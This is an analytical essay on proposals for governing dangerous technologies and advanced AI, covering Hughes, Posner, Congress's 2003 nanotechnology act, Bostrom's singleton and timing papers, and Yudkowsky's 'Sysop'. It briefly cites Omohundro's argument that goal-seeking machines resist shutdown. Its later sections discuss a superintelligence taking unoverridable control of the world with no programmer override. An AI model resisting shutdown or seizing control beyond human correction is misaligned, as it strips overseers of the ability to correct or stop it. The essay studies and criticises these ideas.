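Besides regulation, Hughes wanted national and international funds to pay for safer designs and for defences, because he saw no commercial market for preventing a hypothetical catastrophe. The American government's Bioshield programme had offered drug companies billions of dollars to develop vaccines against biological weapons, but the companies had stayed away because governments would be almost the only customers. Hughes thought antivirus software was an exception and might offer a private model for preparing for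 AI.

He proposed raising the money through a targeted tax on companies that profited from the risky technologies. He wanted to avoid repeating the Price-Anderson Act of the 1950s, which gave the nuclear industry half a billion dollars of public insurance without making it solve the problem of long-term waste. The principle is sound, but he did not say what the tax rate would be, who would collect it or which companies would pay. In 2007 an AI tax might have applied to chip makers, search engines or almost any firm that wrote software.

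Hughes expected the research to achieve only modest results for AI. He thought programming fixed moral laws into a mind that could learn and change would work only about as often as moral education works with people. He still hoped engineers could build in constraints and failsafes. This research would have been close to what SIAI wanted to do, but funded by the public instead of by donations.

### Whether open societies notice danger sooner

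Hughes answered the worry about civil liberties by arguing that freedom helps regulators. He thought the main threats came from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed regimes. In free countries, trade unions, campaigners and independent advisers can investigate a laboratory and raise the alarm, whereas people under an authoritarian government cannot safely report even a suspicious pattern of disease.

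The Soviet Union is good evidence for this. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Japan is a counterexample. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas there in the early 1990s, and although neighbours complained of strange smells, the police did not raid its compound until after it had attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Openness therefore helps only if somebody acts on the warnings it produces. It also does not extend to private companies, which may lawfully keep their research secret even in the freest countries.

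### Whether the failed inspections undermine the plan

Hughes himself supplied much of his critics' evidence. He reported that states had obstructed inspectors who were looking for large plants and a weapon that everyone feared. He was proposing more intrusive inspections of smaller sites, for technologies that most governments and companies wanted. He acknowledged that these inspections would raise stronger objections about commercial secrecy and national sovereignty.

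Enforcement was just as doubtful. Hughes cited the Genocide Convention as an example of the law he had in mind because it provides for the Security Council to act against offenders, but he conceded that the Council had been unable to stop the killing in Darfur. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto any use of force. Two of them, the United States and China, now lead in AI, so the plan's harshest penalty could never lawfully apply to the most likely offenders. Reynolds had already warned that overregulation produces underregulation, and governments will seldom agree to use a penalty as drastic as war, even against a weak state.

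Hughes was too hard on the inspectors when he counted Iraq among the failures. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, and searches after the invasion confirmed this. So inspectors with a few months of access can reach accurate findings even when the host government is hostile. But the findings did not prevent war, because the invading governments did not believe the inspectors and invaded partly over weapons that did not exist.

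Marchant and Sylvester asked how much evasion an agreement can tolerate, and the plan's prospects depend on the answer. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories cheat, because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released. For AI, the answer depends on Yudkowsky's question of whether a single defector could cause a global catastrophe. If a single defector could not, an agency that finds most of the dangerous projects would be worth having.

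Hughes admitted that his plan might sound as quixotic as Joy's. Like Hibbard, he put his faith in a popular movement, in this case a global one, strong enough to overcome both companies and states. He noted that few people had expected the Soviet Union to collapse. That example suggests that politics can change abruptly, but it gives no reason to expect a change in favour of inspection.

### A single administration for nanofactories

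The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in 2002, was preparing for nanofactories, machines that would assemble products from molecules and could also make more nanofactories. It wanted to control one source of the technology instead of inspecting many. It favoured a single international programme to develop the machines and a single international administration to distribute them widely while restricting what they could make.

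Hughes described a design, published by Treder and Phoenix in 2003, that would build the restrictions into the machine. Its encrypted software would prevent tampering and block the manufacture of dangerous devices, and only vetted engineers would have access to the source code. In *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006), Treder argued for developing global policies quickly, with many groups taking part, because he feared that the technology might arrive before the policies did.

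In testimony submitted to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2003, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute argued that a project to develop molecular manufacturing would for the time being have to be large, and therefore easy to monitor. As laboratory equipment improved, however, smaller projects could succeed in places that were harder to watch. She thought the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project in a location where all interested parties could observe it, and cited estimates that it would take 10 to 15 years.

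The plan would leave fewer secret projects to find than Hughes's, because a country that can get cheap nanofactories from the administration has less reason to build its own. But the plan depends on the lock, because if someone disabled it on one machine, that machine could build any number of unlocked copies and the administration would lose its monopoly.

The method applies only partly to AI. A developer that keeps an AI on its own computers can refuse requests, just as the administration would refuse blueprints. But officials could examine each blueprint before a factory used it, whereas a general-purpose AI receives requests that nobody has anticipated and must itself judge which are dangerous.

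### Posner's science court and review board

Posner sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and taught law at the University of Chicago. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) he argued that governments neglected unlikely disasters and that cost-benefit analysis could help to correct this. A hostile review, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004), listed several institutions he proposed:

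- a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research projects
- a federal review board with the power to forbid dangerous scientific research
- an international environmental protection agency, under the United Nations, to enforce a modified version of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

WBUR's radio programme *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), on which Posner appeared, described him as also open to restricting what foreign students could study and to torturing terrorists.

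In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a science court where scientists on opposing sides would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientific judges. The court would rule only on facts and leave policy to elected officials. The government never set one up.

A controversy over a particle accelerator shows how hard its cases could be. Before a new machine started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter around it and shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. Parson reports that physicists at the European laboratory CERN put the upper limit on the probability at 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's team put it at 1 in 500,000, but alternative assumptions gave 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion.

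Multiplying these limits by a world population of about 6 billion gives the greatest number of expected deaths a year that each estimate allows.

| Estimate | Upper limit on annual probability | Expected deaths a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1 in 500 million | 12 |
| Brookhaven, main case | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, high case | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Brookhaven, low case | 1 in 500 billion | 0.012 |

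For comparison, Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. A court would probably have stopped the machine if it relied on Brookhaven's high case, and let it run if it relied on CERN's figure. Most experts considered the accident extremely unlikely for theoretical reasons, and the limits show only how much risk the evidence could not rule out.

The physicists could calculate a limit on the risk because cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligent machines, so a science court hearing a case about AI would have had only the kind of arguments that Yudkowsky and Hibbard were exchanging by email.

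According to Parson, Posner quickly set aside superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people, along with self-replicating nanomachines, because they would need decades of scientific advance. He concentrated on asteroids, accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. In the blog review *Catastrophe*, Peter (2005), a stock market speculator, praised Posner's book for its treatment of neglected disasters but was disappointed that it paid so little attention to AI.

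Of the institutions Posner proposed, the review board could most easily have dealt with AI, because it could forbid research. The science court would have reviewed government projects, but companies do most of the leading work on AI. The board would still have had to learn of a project before forbidding it, and its orders would not have applied outside the United States.

Critics objected to the transfer of power. The review that Marginal Revolution quoted called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and argued that only political negotiation can settle differences over risk. *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* (2006), from the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, suggested that the book might be "his most statist work yet". Parson objected to the method instead. He was persuaded that each danger should be taken more seriously, but thought the case rested on separate arguments for each one,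 because Posner had developed his general framework thinly and applied it unevenly. That matters for a standing board, which needs a rule it can apply to each new technology.

### Congress and AI that exceeds human capacity

Peterson testified at a House hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The other witnesses were Kurzweil, the chemist Vicki Colvin and the political theorist Langdon Winner. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, told them that intelligence was the most explosive thing in the universe, since it had given people nuclear fusion. He said that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb and the need for controls on nuclear weapons.

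Sherman asked each witness how long any branch of nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029, and Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30, and added that she was surprised to hear the question in Congress. Winner hoped it would never happen, and wondered why the public should pay to create a successor to the human species.

The witnesses also discussed who should study such matters. Colvin estimated that less than 1 per cent of nearly $1 billion in planned nanotechnology funding was for research on social, ethical and environmental effects. She suggested 5 per cent, citing the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Winner wanted citizens' panels as well as experts, and said people should begin to explore new transnational institutions. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, feared that these proposals would put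 sociologists in charge of engineers.

Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, tried to reserve the 5 per cent in the nanotechnology bill, but the House Science Committee rejected the proposal, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). The committee accepted another amendment from Sherman, which, according to a committee announcement carried by SpaceNews, clarified that research on social and ethical concerns included the implications of the "possible development of non-human intelligence". The House also adopted a version of Winner's citizens' panels, which he described in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003) on his blog, Technopolis.

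President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003. It requires the government's nanotechnology programme to ensure that people consider ethical and social concerns during development, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". That phrase is clearer about AI than the earlier wording, "non-human intelligence", but it leaves out engineered animals, which the earlier wording could have covered and which worried Sherman at least as much as computers did.

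The Act gave work related to the clause to several bodies:

- The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office was to support the programme and arrange public discussions.
- The National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel was to advise the president, including on whether the programme dealt adequately with ethical and social concerns.
- The American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center was to study the technology's effects and recommend ways to prevent problems.
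- The National Research Council, an existing adviser to the government, was to review the programme regularly. It was also to conduct a one-time study of whether responsible development required standards, guidelines or strategies.

The topics for the one-time study included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. Apart from AI, these topics closely resemble those in the Foresight Guidelines. These bodies could produce knowledge and suggest standards, but the Act gave none of them the power to inspect or stop an AI project.

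There is little sign that any of them seriously investigated AI beyond human capacity. The president gave the advisory panel's duties to his existing council of science advisers. The National Research Council's first review, published in 2006, discussed responsible development mainly in terms of how nanomaterials affect health and the environment. The National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology in society, and the one at Arizona State University studied human enhancement, Sherman's other subject.

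The law made the issue easy to neglect. It required officials to ensure that people "considered" it, but set no test for whether they had. It also treated AI as a by-product of nanotechnology, so the job went to people who knew about materials and chemistry. The law reserved no money for the work either. It authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years, according to The Scientist's *US Congress OKs nanotech bill*, so the 5 per cent that Sherman and Bell had wanted would have come to about $184 million, probably far more than anyone had ever spent on the risks of advanced AI.

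Sherman returned to the subject in *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), telling a conference that the witnesses in 2003 had agreed on roughly 25 years, although only two of the four had given a figure near that. He compared an intelligent computer without ambition to his washing machine, which does not mind being turned off, and said he had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build useful machines that lacked self-awareness or at least ambition. Such machines may be harder to build than they sound. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards.

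He submitted much the same statement to the House Science Committee in 2019. The clause was still law when Congress last amended the Act in December 2022, yet Sherman has since proposed a separate bill on AI that becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. His office writes in its summary of the bill that "virtually no research" addresses how to prevent this. That is an exaggeration, since AI companies and universities now do a fair amount of such research. But the field grew mostly out of charities like SIAI, universities and the companies, and the bodies that Congress told to consider the matter in 2003 contributed little.

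## Nick Bostrom's international framework, last-resort force and the singleton

Hughes's harshest penalty, military force, depended on agreement in the Security Council. In the last section of *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already recommended an international framework for reducing existential risks, but also argued that a powerful country or coalition should be ready to act without international agreement. He wanted an international security system that could prevent arms races, but he did not design an agency, and he considered the choice of policies for creating the system beyond the scope of his paper.

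### Why states would have to share the cost

In economics, a public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, such as the light from a lighthouse. Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good, because a measure that prevents human extinction protects every country, as well as future generations, who cannot contribute. Suppose a monitoring programme costs $10 billion a year and is worth $1 billion a year to each of 100 countries. The benefits are ten times the cost, but no country would gain by paying alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Bostrom therefore wanted a framework that shared the cost and responsibility fairly among all people. If that proved impossible, he would accept an unfair system that provided roughly the right amount of protection.

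Even if countries shared the costs, a ban by most of them on a destructive form of nanotechnology might make nobody safer if a few less scrupulous ones carried on. The others could offer to pay them to join, but Bostrom warned that strategic bargaining might defeat a treaty even if it would make everyone better off. For example, a treaty might be worth $100 billion to its supporters but fail unless ten more countries sign. Each of the ten knows that its signature is indispensable. If each demands $15 billion, the total is $150 billion and the supporters give up, although a lower price would have suited everyone.

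Some of Bostrom's proposals needed much less agreement. He suggested more money for tracking asteroids, and a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they began. Such reviews often relied on researchers with a personal stake in the experiment. The watchdog resembled Posner's later review board, except that Bostrom did not mention giving it the power to forbid anything.

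### Force against a state that refuses

In Bostrom's example, a laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. Designs for destructive replicators may already be on the internet, and a reliable defence will be much harder to build than the replicators. Bostrom argued that hostile states, hate groups and perhaps lone individuals would soon have assemblers, and that one of them would eventually destroy the biosphere. In his view, the only option was to stop the technology from spreading until a defence was in place.

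Bostrom proposed that governments temporarily restrict the use of assemblers, rather than ban them, and accept thorough monitoring. If a country refused, the coalition would first pressure it to join, then threaten force and, if necessary, use it. He thought that developing the technology without adequate regulation was itself an act of aggression, since it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

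Bostrom reserved force as a last resort for cases where inaction would probably lead to an existential catastrophe. It should go no further than reducing the threat to an acceptable level, and the attackers might owe compensation to the attacked country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions. He also wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance, because democracies would otherwise struggle to act before a visible disaster, and the first disaster might leave no chance to respond.

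These are serious limits, but Bostrom did not say who would decide whether a case met them, so a government that wanted to attack would decide for itself.

### Error, abuse and incentives to race

The example assumes facts that a real government would have to find out, such as how soon a defence will be ready and whether the other country can still be persuaded. Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks, and published it a year before the invasion of Iraq showed how wrong governments can be about another country's weapons. His advice not to wait for a demonstration makes such mistakes more likely, because the attackers have to act on a forecast. He could fairly reply that waiting may be a far worse mistake, but this depends on the forecast being reasonably good.

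The danger grows with the number of countries able to attack. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a general form of this problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which enough actors can each take a step alone that one of them probably will, even when it is very unwise. Suppose five countries independently assess a harmless project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of concluding that it must attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Requiring several countries to agree would lower that chance but bring back the delays that made Bostrom consider unilateral action.

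A country strong enough to enforce the rules could also abuse them. It might call a rival's civilian factory a threat, or keep assemblers for itself after taking them from everyone else. Bostrom wrote in the 2002 paper that advances which help attack and defence equally are still desirable if they come from "countries we identify as responsible", because they widen those countries' lead over potential adversaries. This makes the worry about abuse more pressing, since every government identifies itself as responsible.

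The threat of attack may also speed up the work it is meant to stop. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A country that expects an attack on its assembler project has similar reasons to hide it, hurry it or get nuclear weapons first. Bostrom did not explain what the coalition should do about a state that refused to cooperate and could retaliate with nuclear weapons. His threat is most credible against weak countries, but economic pressure also works best on them. A policy of pre-emptive attack would strengthen the incentives to arm early that Gubrud had described.

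### Which technology should come first

Bostrom's argument for force was about nanotechnology, not AI projects. Some recent proposals, by contrast, would use the threat of force to deter rival AI projects. In the same paper, Bostrom recommended reaching superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks.

The recommendation was part of a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The policy resembles Yudkowsky's selective support but includes deliberate delay. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. Governments could still influence the order in which technologies arrived. In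 biology, they could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons and the means to deliver them. In nanotechnology, they could try to deploy defences before many countries had the means of attack.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology because it would help more with nanotechnology than nanotechnology would help with it. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI first for much the same reason. A superintelligence could advise on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology as a whole, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence. Bostrom's main exception was that nanotechnology would help greatly if the best route to superintelligence was uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer.

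Bostrom accepted that superintelligence was dangerous, but argued that people would have to face the danger eventually. When they should do so is a separate question, because the danger may shrink as researchers learn more. Suppose other technologies carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year until superintelligence removes it, and creating superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk. Creating it now gives an 80 per cent chance of survival. If ten years of research would cut the AI risk to 10 per cent, waiting gives 0.99¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 81 per cent. If the research would cut it only to 15 per cent, waiting gives about 77 per cent. The case for haste therefore depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which Bostrom did not estimate in 2002.

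AI has advanced far ahead of molecular manufacturing, which is roughly the order Bostrom wanted, and nobody has built a general assembler. Commercial demand has had more to do with this than anyone's policy on existential risk.

### The singleton

The appendix to the 2002 paper describes a slower danger, in which competition eliminates whatever people value. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans. Those that spent resources on art, play or other unproductive "hobbies" would be outcompeted by those that only worked and multiplied. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a singleton, his term for a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

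Bostrom (2006) developed the idea in *What is a Singleton?*, which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It must also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be a government, or even an organisation with offices and staff.

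| Arrangement | Singleton? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations today | No | Its powerful members can defy it |
| A secure democratic world republic | Yes | Nobody can challenge its decisions, though voters can change them |
| A world government on Earth with independent space colonies in reach | No | The colonies are outside its control |
| A company that alone makes advanced AI but has to obey a government | No | The government has the final say |
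| A friendly superintelligence that nobody can threaten or thwart | Yes | It has the final say, even if it seldom intervenes |
| A moral code that everyone follows and enforces | Yes, if it produces coordinated action | People with common rules can act as one agency |

A world state is therefore only one kind of singleton, and a weak world state would not qualify. A monopoly on AI could become a singleton if the developer used its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought this was a plausible result of a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology.

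A singleton can contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems. It could end arms races, for example, or prevent a race to colonise space from using up resources that everyone shares. It could also solve the bargaining problem that makes treaties fail, since no holdout could refuse.

The same power makes a bad singleton extremely dangerous. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous policy, its people may emigrate, other states may intervene, and more successful neighbours provide an example. These checks would be missing under a bad singleton because it has no neighbours. With good enough surveillance or mind control, it might last forever. Bostrom had included repressive world governments among his existential disasters in 2002, so a singleton might cause the kind of outcome its supporters want it to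 prevent.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. Since 1945 the trend has been less clear. United Nations membership has risen from 51 to 193, largely because empires and federations broke up. Better surveillance might favour a singleton, but he thought cryptography might make centralised control harder. He did not recommend creating one by whatever means were available, and warned that trying to impose one on powerful opponents could be damaging and dangerous.

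### From dangerous states to dangerous individuals

In 2002 Bostrom described intervention against a state that refused to regulate one dangerous technology. By 2019 he was asking what the world would need to survive any such technology. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

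The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

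Bostrom now saw more clearly that differential technological development, though helpful, might only buy time. It cannot protect a world where destruction remains easier than defence no matter how far technology advances. General protection would require both extremely effective "preventive policing" within states and strong global governance between them. As an extreme illustration, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He estimated that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

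This greatly widened the case for coercion. A state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy might now be a danger to everyone, like a failed state that shelters pirates. An effective global institution could compel it to comply. Bostrom added that it would be enough for the hypothesis if one dominant superpower could impose a solution in an emergency.

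Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should build such a system. He left open whether the hypothesis was true, and acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government could end political progress. He also argued that a government might have only hours or days to respond to a black ball, too little time to build the system from nothing. But a system built in advance could fall into the wrong hands even if no black ball ever appeared. Anyone who wants to build it now therefore has to show that the unknown technology is more dangerous than the system, a comparison Bostrom did not attempt.

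AI had a smaller part in the argument than its title might suggest today. Bostrom listed it with biological weapons and drone swarms as a possible source of a black ball. In a note, he wrote that a race to superintelligence might force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful. Mass surveillance of individuals would not solve that problem, because the competitors would be companies and governments.

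### Shareholders instead of a world agency

Bostrom's most detailed recent proposal is for AI itself, and relies on ownership more than force. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under a host government's rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. A rival power could then buy some of the profits and votes instead of sabotaging the project or racing against it. The host government could still block a product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the company. To make the promise credible, a group of foreign governments might hold cryptographic keys that could together shut down the data centres.

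Bostrom argued that ownership through shares would be less unequal than a national project. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, would be about 0.96. He estimated that it was perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, which is still extremely unequal. Selling shares is a way of paying possible holdouts. Because the company does not need every country to buy, it avoids the bargaining problem of 2002, but it also cannot make every country stop its own project. Bostrom conceded that the prospect of owning shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to do so.

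Another weakness of the model is that the influential shareholders who are supposed to protect the company from confiscation would have the same financial reason to resist a safety regulator that wanted to stop its work. Bostrom's main defence was that an agency like the IAEA might take many years or decades to become effective, whereas investors can already buy shares in several AI developers. He described the model as "basically the status quo" and said he did not have very high conviction in it.

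### How long to wait

A year later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considered only the interests of people already alive, and assumed that they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and ends ageing. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

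He then allowed for waiting while safety improves. In the simplest version of this model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of about nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent, and about eight months for 20 per cent. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. After that, another year of waiting would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than the research would save.

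Few people would knowingly accept a 19 per cent chance of human extinction, and Bostrom's 2002 rule of thumb would have given a very different answer. He proposed maximising the probability of any outcome that avoids existential disaster, so a delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the total risk of such a disaster, even if many people died of old age in the meantime. He noticed the conflict at the time, writing that a delay of eighty years could itself be an existential disaster if a good future has to include most people now alive. He did not try to settle whether it has to include them.

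In many of the 2026 paper's more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most about safety once they could test the actual system. Bostrom summarised this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He preferred a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but noted that leads are now only a few months. He thought a government moratorium was more likely to last too long or shift work to the military. A worldwide prohibition might become permanent, and enforcing it might lead to a totalitarian system. Without tight enforcement, work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. His argument for last-resort force had left most of these dangers unanswered.

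Readers have taken *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as advice to hurry. Clark (2026) introduced it in the AI newsletter *Import AI 445* with the words "we should go for it". Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, read it as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a fair reading of many of the model's results, but Bostrom wrote that the analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to an online version, he said he had also meant to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but had left that for future work, "which might never get done".

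## An AI as the governing institution: the Sysop and the Singularity Steward

One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton was a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart. Yudkowsky was already defending such an AI, the "Sysop", on the Extropians list in March 2000. In 2004 Ben Goertzel proposed a less powerful one, the "Singularity Steward", to hold back dangerous technology while people worked out what to do about it. Either AI would do the inspecting and enforcing that Hibbard and Hughes wanted to give to officials, and no government could keep it out. But nobody could overrule it either, so its builders would have to make it safe before it took control.

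### An operating system for the solar system

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. An operating system lets each program do as it likes in its own memory but stops it from overwriting another program's. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that would do the same for all the matter in the solar system, and called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask it for almost anything, including greater intelligence. It would refuse to kill someone for them, give them more than their share of resources, or upload another person against that person's will, but otherwise it would not interfere. For example, people could do anything they wanted with their own property, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message.

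Yudkowsky also sketched how this might begin after a hard takeoff. A Friendly AI would develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, make itself into the Sysop and spread tiny machines across the Earth. Everyone could then stay on Earth or upload into a computer with a six-billionth share of the solar system. Uploads might make so many copies of themselves that they fell into poverty within seconds, so anyone who created a new citizen might have to give that citizen a minimum amount of computing power.

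### Why one AI instead of many

Yudkowsky's starting point was Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. The polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky did not believe this would last. He argued that if each new superintelligent AI founded its own polis, most of the AIs might be good, but with enough of them, one would eventually be an aggressor. It would consume everyone without the protection of an existing superintelligence.

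Perfect defences would not solve the problem, because they would also protect tyrants. The ruler of a well-defended polis could create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody could break in to stop it. A Sysop running underneath every polis would prevent both the conquest and the torture.

The card argument is persuasive only if one aggressor can defeat all the other AIs. If each new AI has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, a group of a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, whereas a single Sysop built to the same standard has a 1 per cent chance of being one. But the good AIs in the group might be able to contain an aggressor, which nobody could do with a bad Sysop. The argument about tyranny is harder to answer because it requires only one cruel ruler and no war.

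In the March 2000 exchange, Yudkowsky argued for a Sysop on grounds of self-interest. His opponent, D. den Otter, preferred to upload himself and look after his own safety. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a thousand people doing this. He argued that if attack is easier than defence, they would fight until one of them owned the solar system. But nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass, so each would do better to accept a thousandth of it and survive. Since none of them could trust the others to keep such a bargain, they would build a Sysop to enforce it. Thomas Hobbes made a similar case for an absolute sovereign in 1651. Yudkowsky's argument explains why rivals might want an enforcer, but not how they would agree on who should write its rules.

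### Leaving the decision to the AI

Yudkowsky thought that the AI, not its programmers, should decide whether there would be a Sysop. In his design, the AI would choose one only if it expected good consequences. It would reject the idea if it learned that many AIs could live together safely, that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that people who hated Sysops would suffer more than the victims of tyrannical polises. In December 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He thought it worth discussing because it showed that the problem of war between superhuman minds could be solved.

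Others looked for a version of the Sysop idea that people would find easier to accept. Gordon Worley suggested a "Unix" scenario, in which the basic rules of the environment, rather than a conscious ruler, would make harm impossible. Yudkowsky considered this less plausible but psychologically better, because people instinctively treat a powerful mind as a tribal chief who will boss them around. The writer Damien Broderick proposed names such as "Custodian" and "Steward", though he found the idea "rather offensive however it's parsed".

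Leaving the decision to the AI avoids a dispute among its programmers about how to govern everyone else, but it also leaves everyone else without a vote. A legislature can repeal a law that creates an agency, while people living under a Sysop could only try to persuade it. In May 2001 Samantha Atkins called the idea of a Sysop "a little too pat" and warned Yudkowsky that many people, including extropians, were uncomfortable with the prospect of one coming to save them.

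### Perfect enforcement

Den Otter compared the Sysop to a government that gives everyone an implant to monitor and correct their behaviour. Most people would refuse such an implant, and he asked why greater intelligence would make it acceptable. Yudkowsky answered that people distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, and that an AI has no more reason to become corrupt than a robot has to lust after women. This is a fair reply to the fear that the AI will become selfish, but it does not cover an AI that faithfully pursues a goal its builders got wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that danger in the same message, agreeing with den Otter that an AI's motives were "a coinflip" between being nice and wiping everyone out. He still wanted to go ahead quickly, because he thought the alternatives were worse.

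Den Otter also asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided that the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of doing without one. An override would make its holders the real rulers of the solar system. Yudkowsky acknowledged that without one, the programmers would have to succeed at the first attempt.

In June 2002 another Extropian, Eugen Leitl, argued that absolute enforcement is evil whatever the rules. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between making a shooting impossible and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the threat works less well and causes more fear and pain. He pointed out that society already outlaws slavery, and argued that a Sysop would simply make that ban effective.

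The history of slavery also supplies a good argument for Leitl's side. Before 1865, Americans who helped slaves escape were breaking federal law, and they could do so because enforcement was imperfect. If enforcement were perfect, nobody could disobey a bad rule, so the rules would have to be right from the start. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would recognise the force of Leitl's argument if it was sound. The same answer could be given to any objection, and its strength depends on how good the AI is.

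He thought it was fine to block a harmful act, but "entirely evil" to adjust people's minds so that they never planned one. This limit would be hard to keep in a world of uploads. The Sysop was also supposed to stop people from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it, so it would have to examine what their computers were doing. An uploaded person's thoughts also run on a computer, so the Sysop would have to examine those too.

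### Whether people could leave

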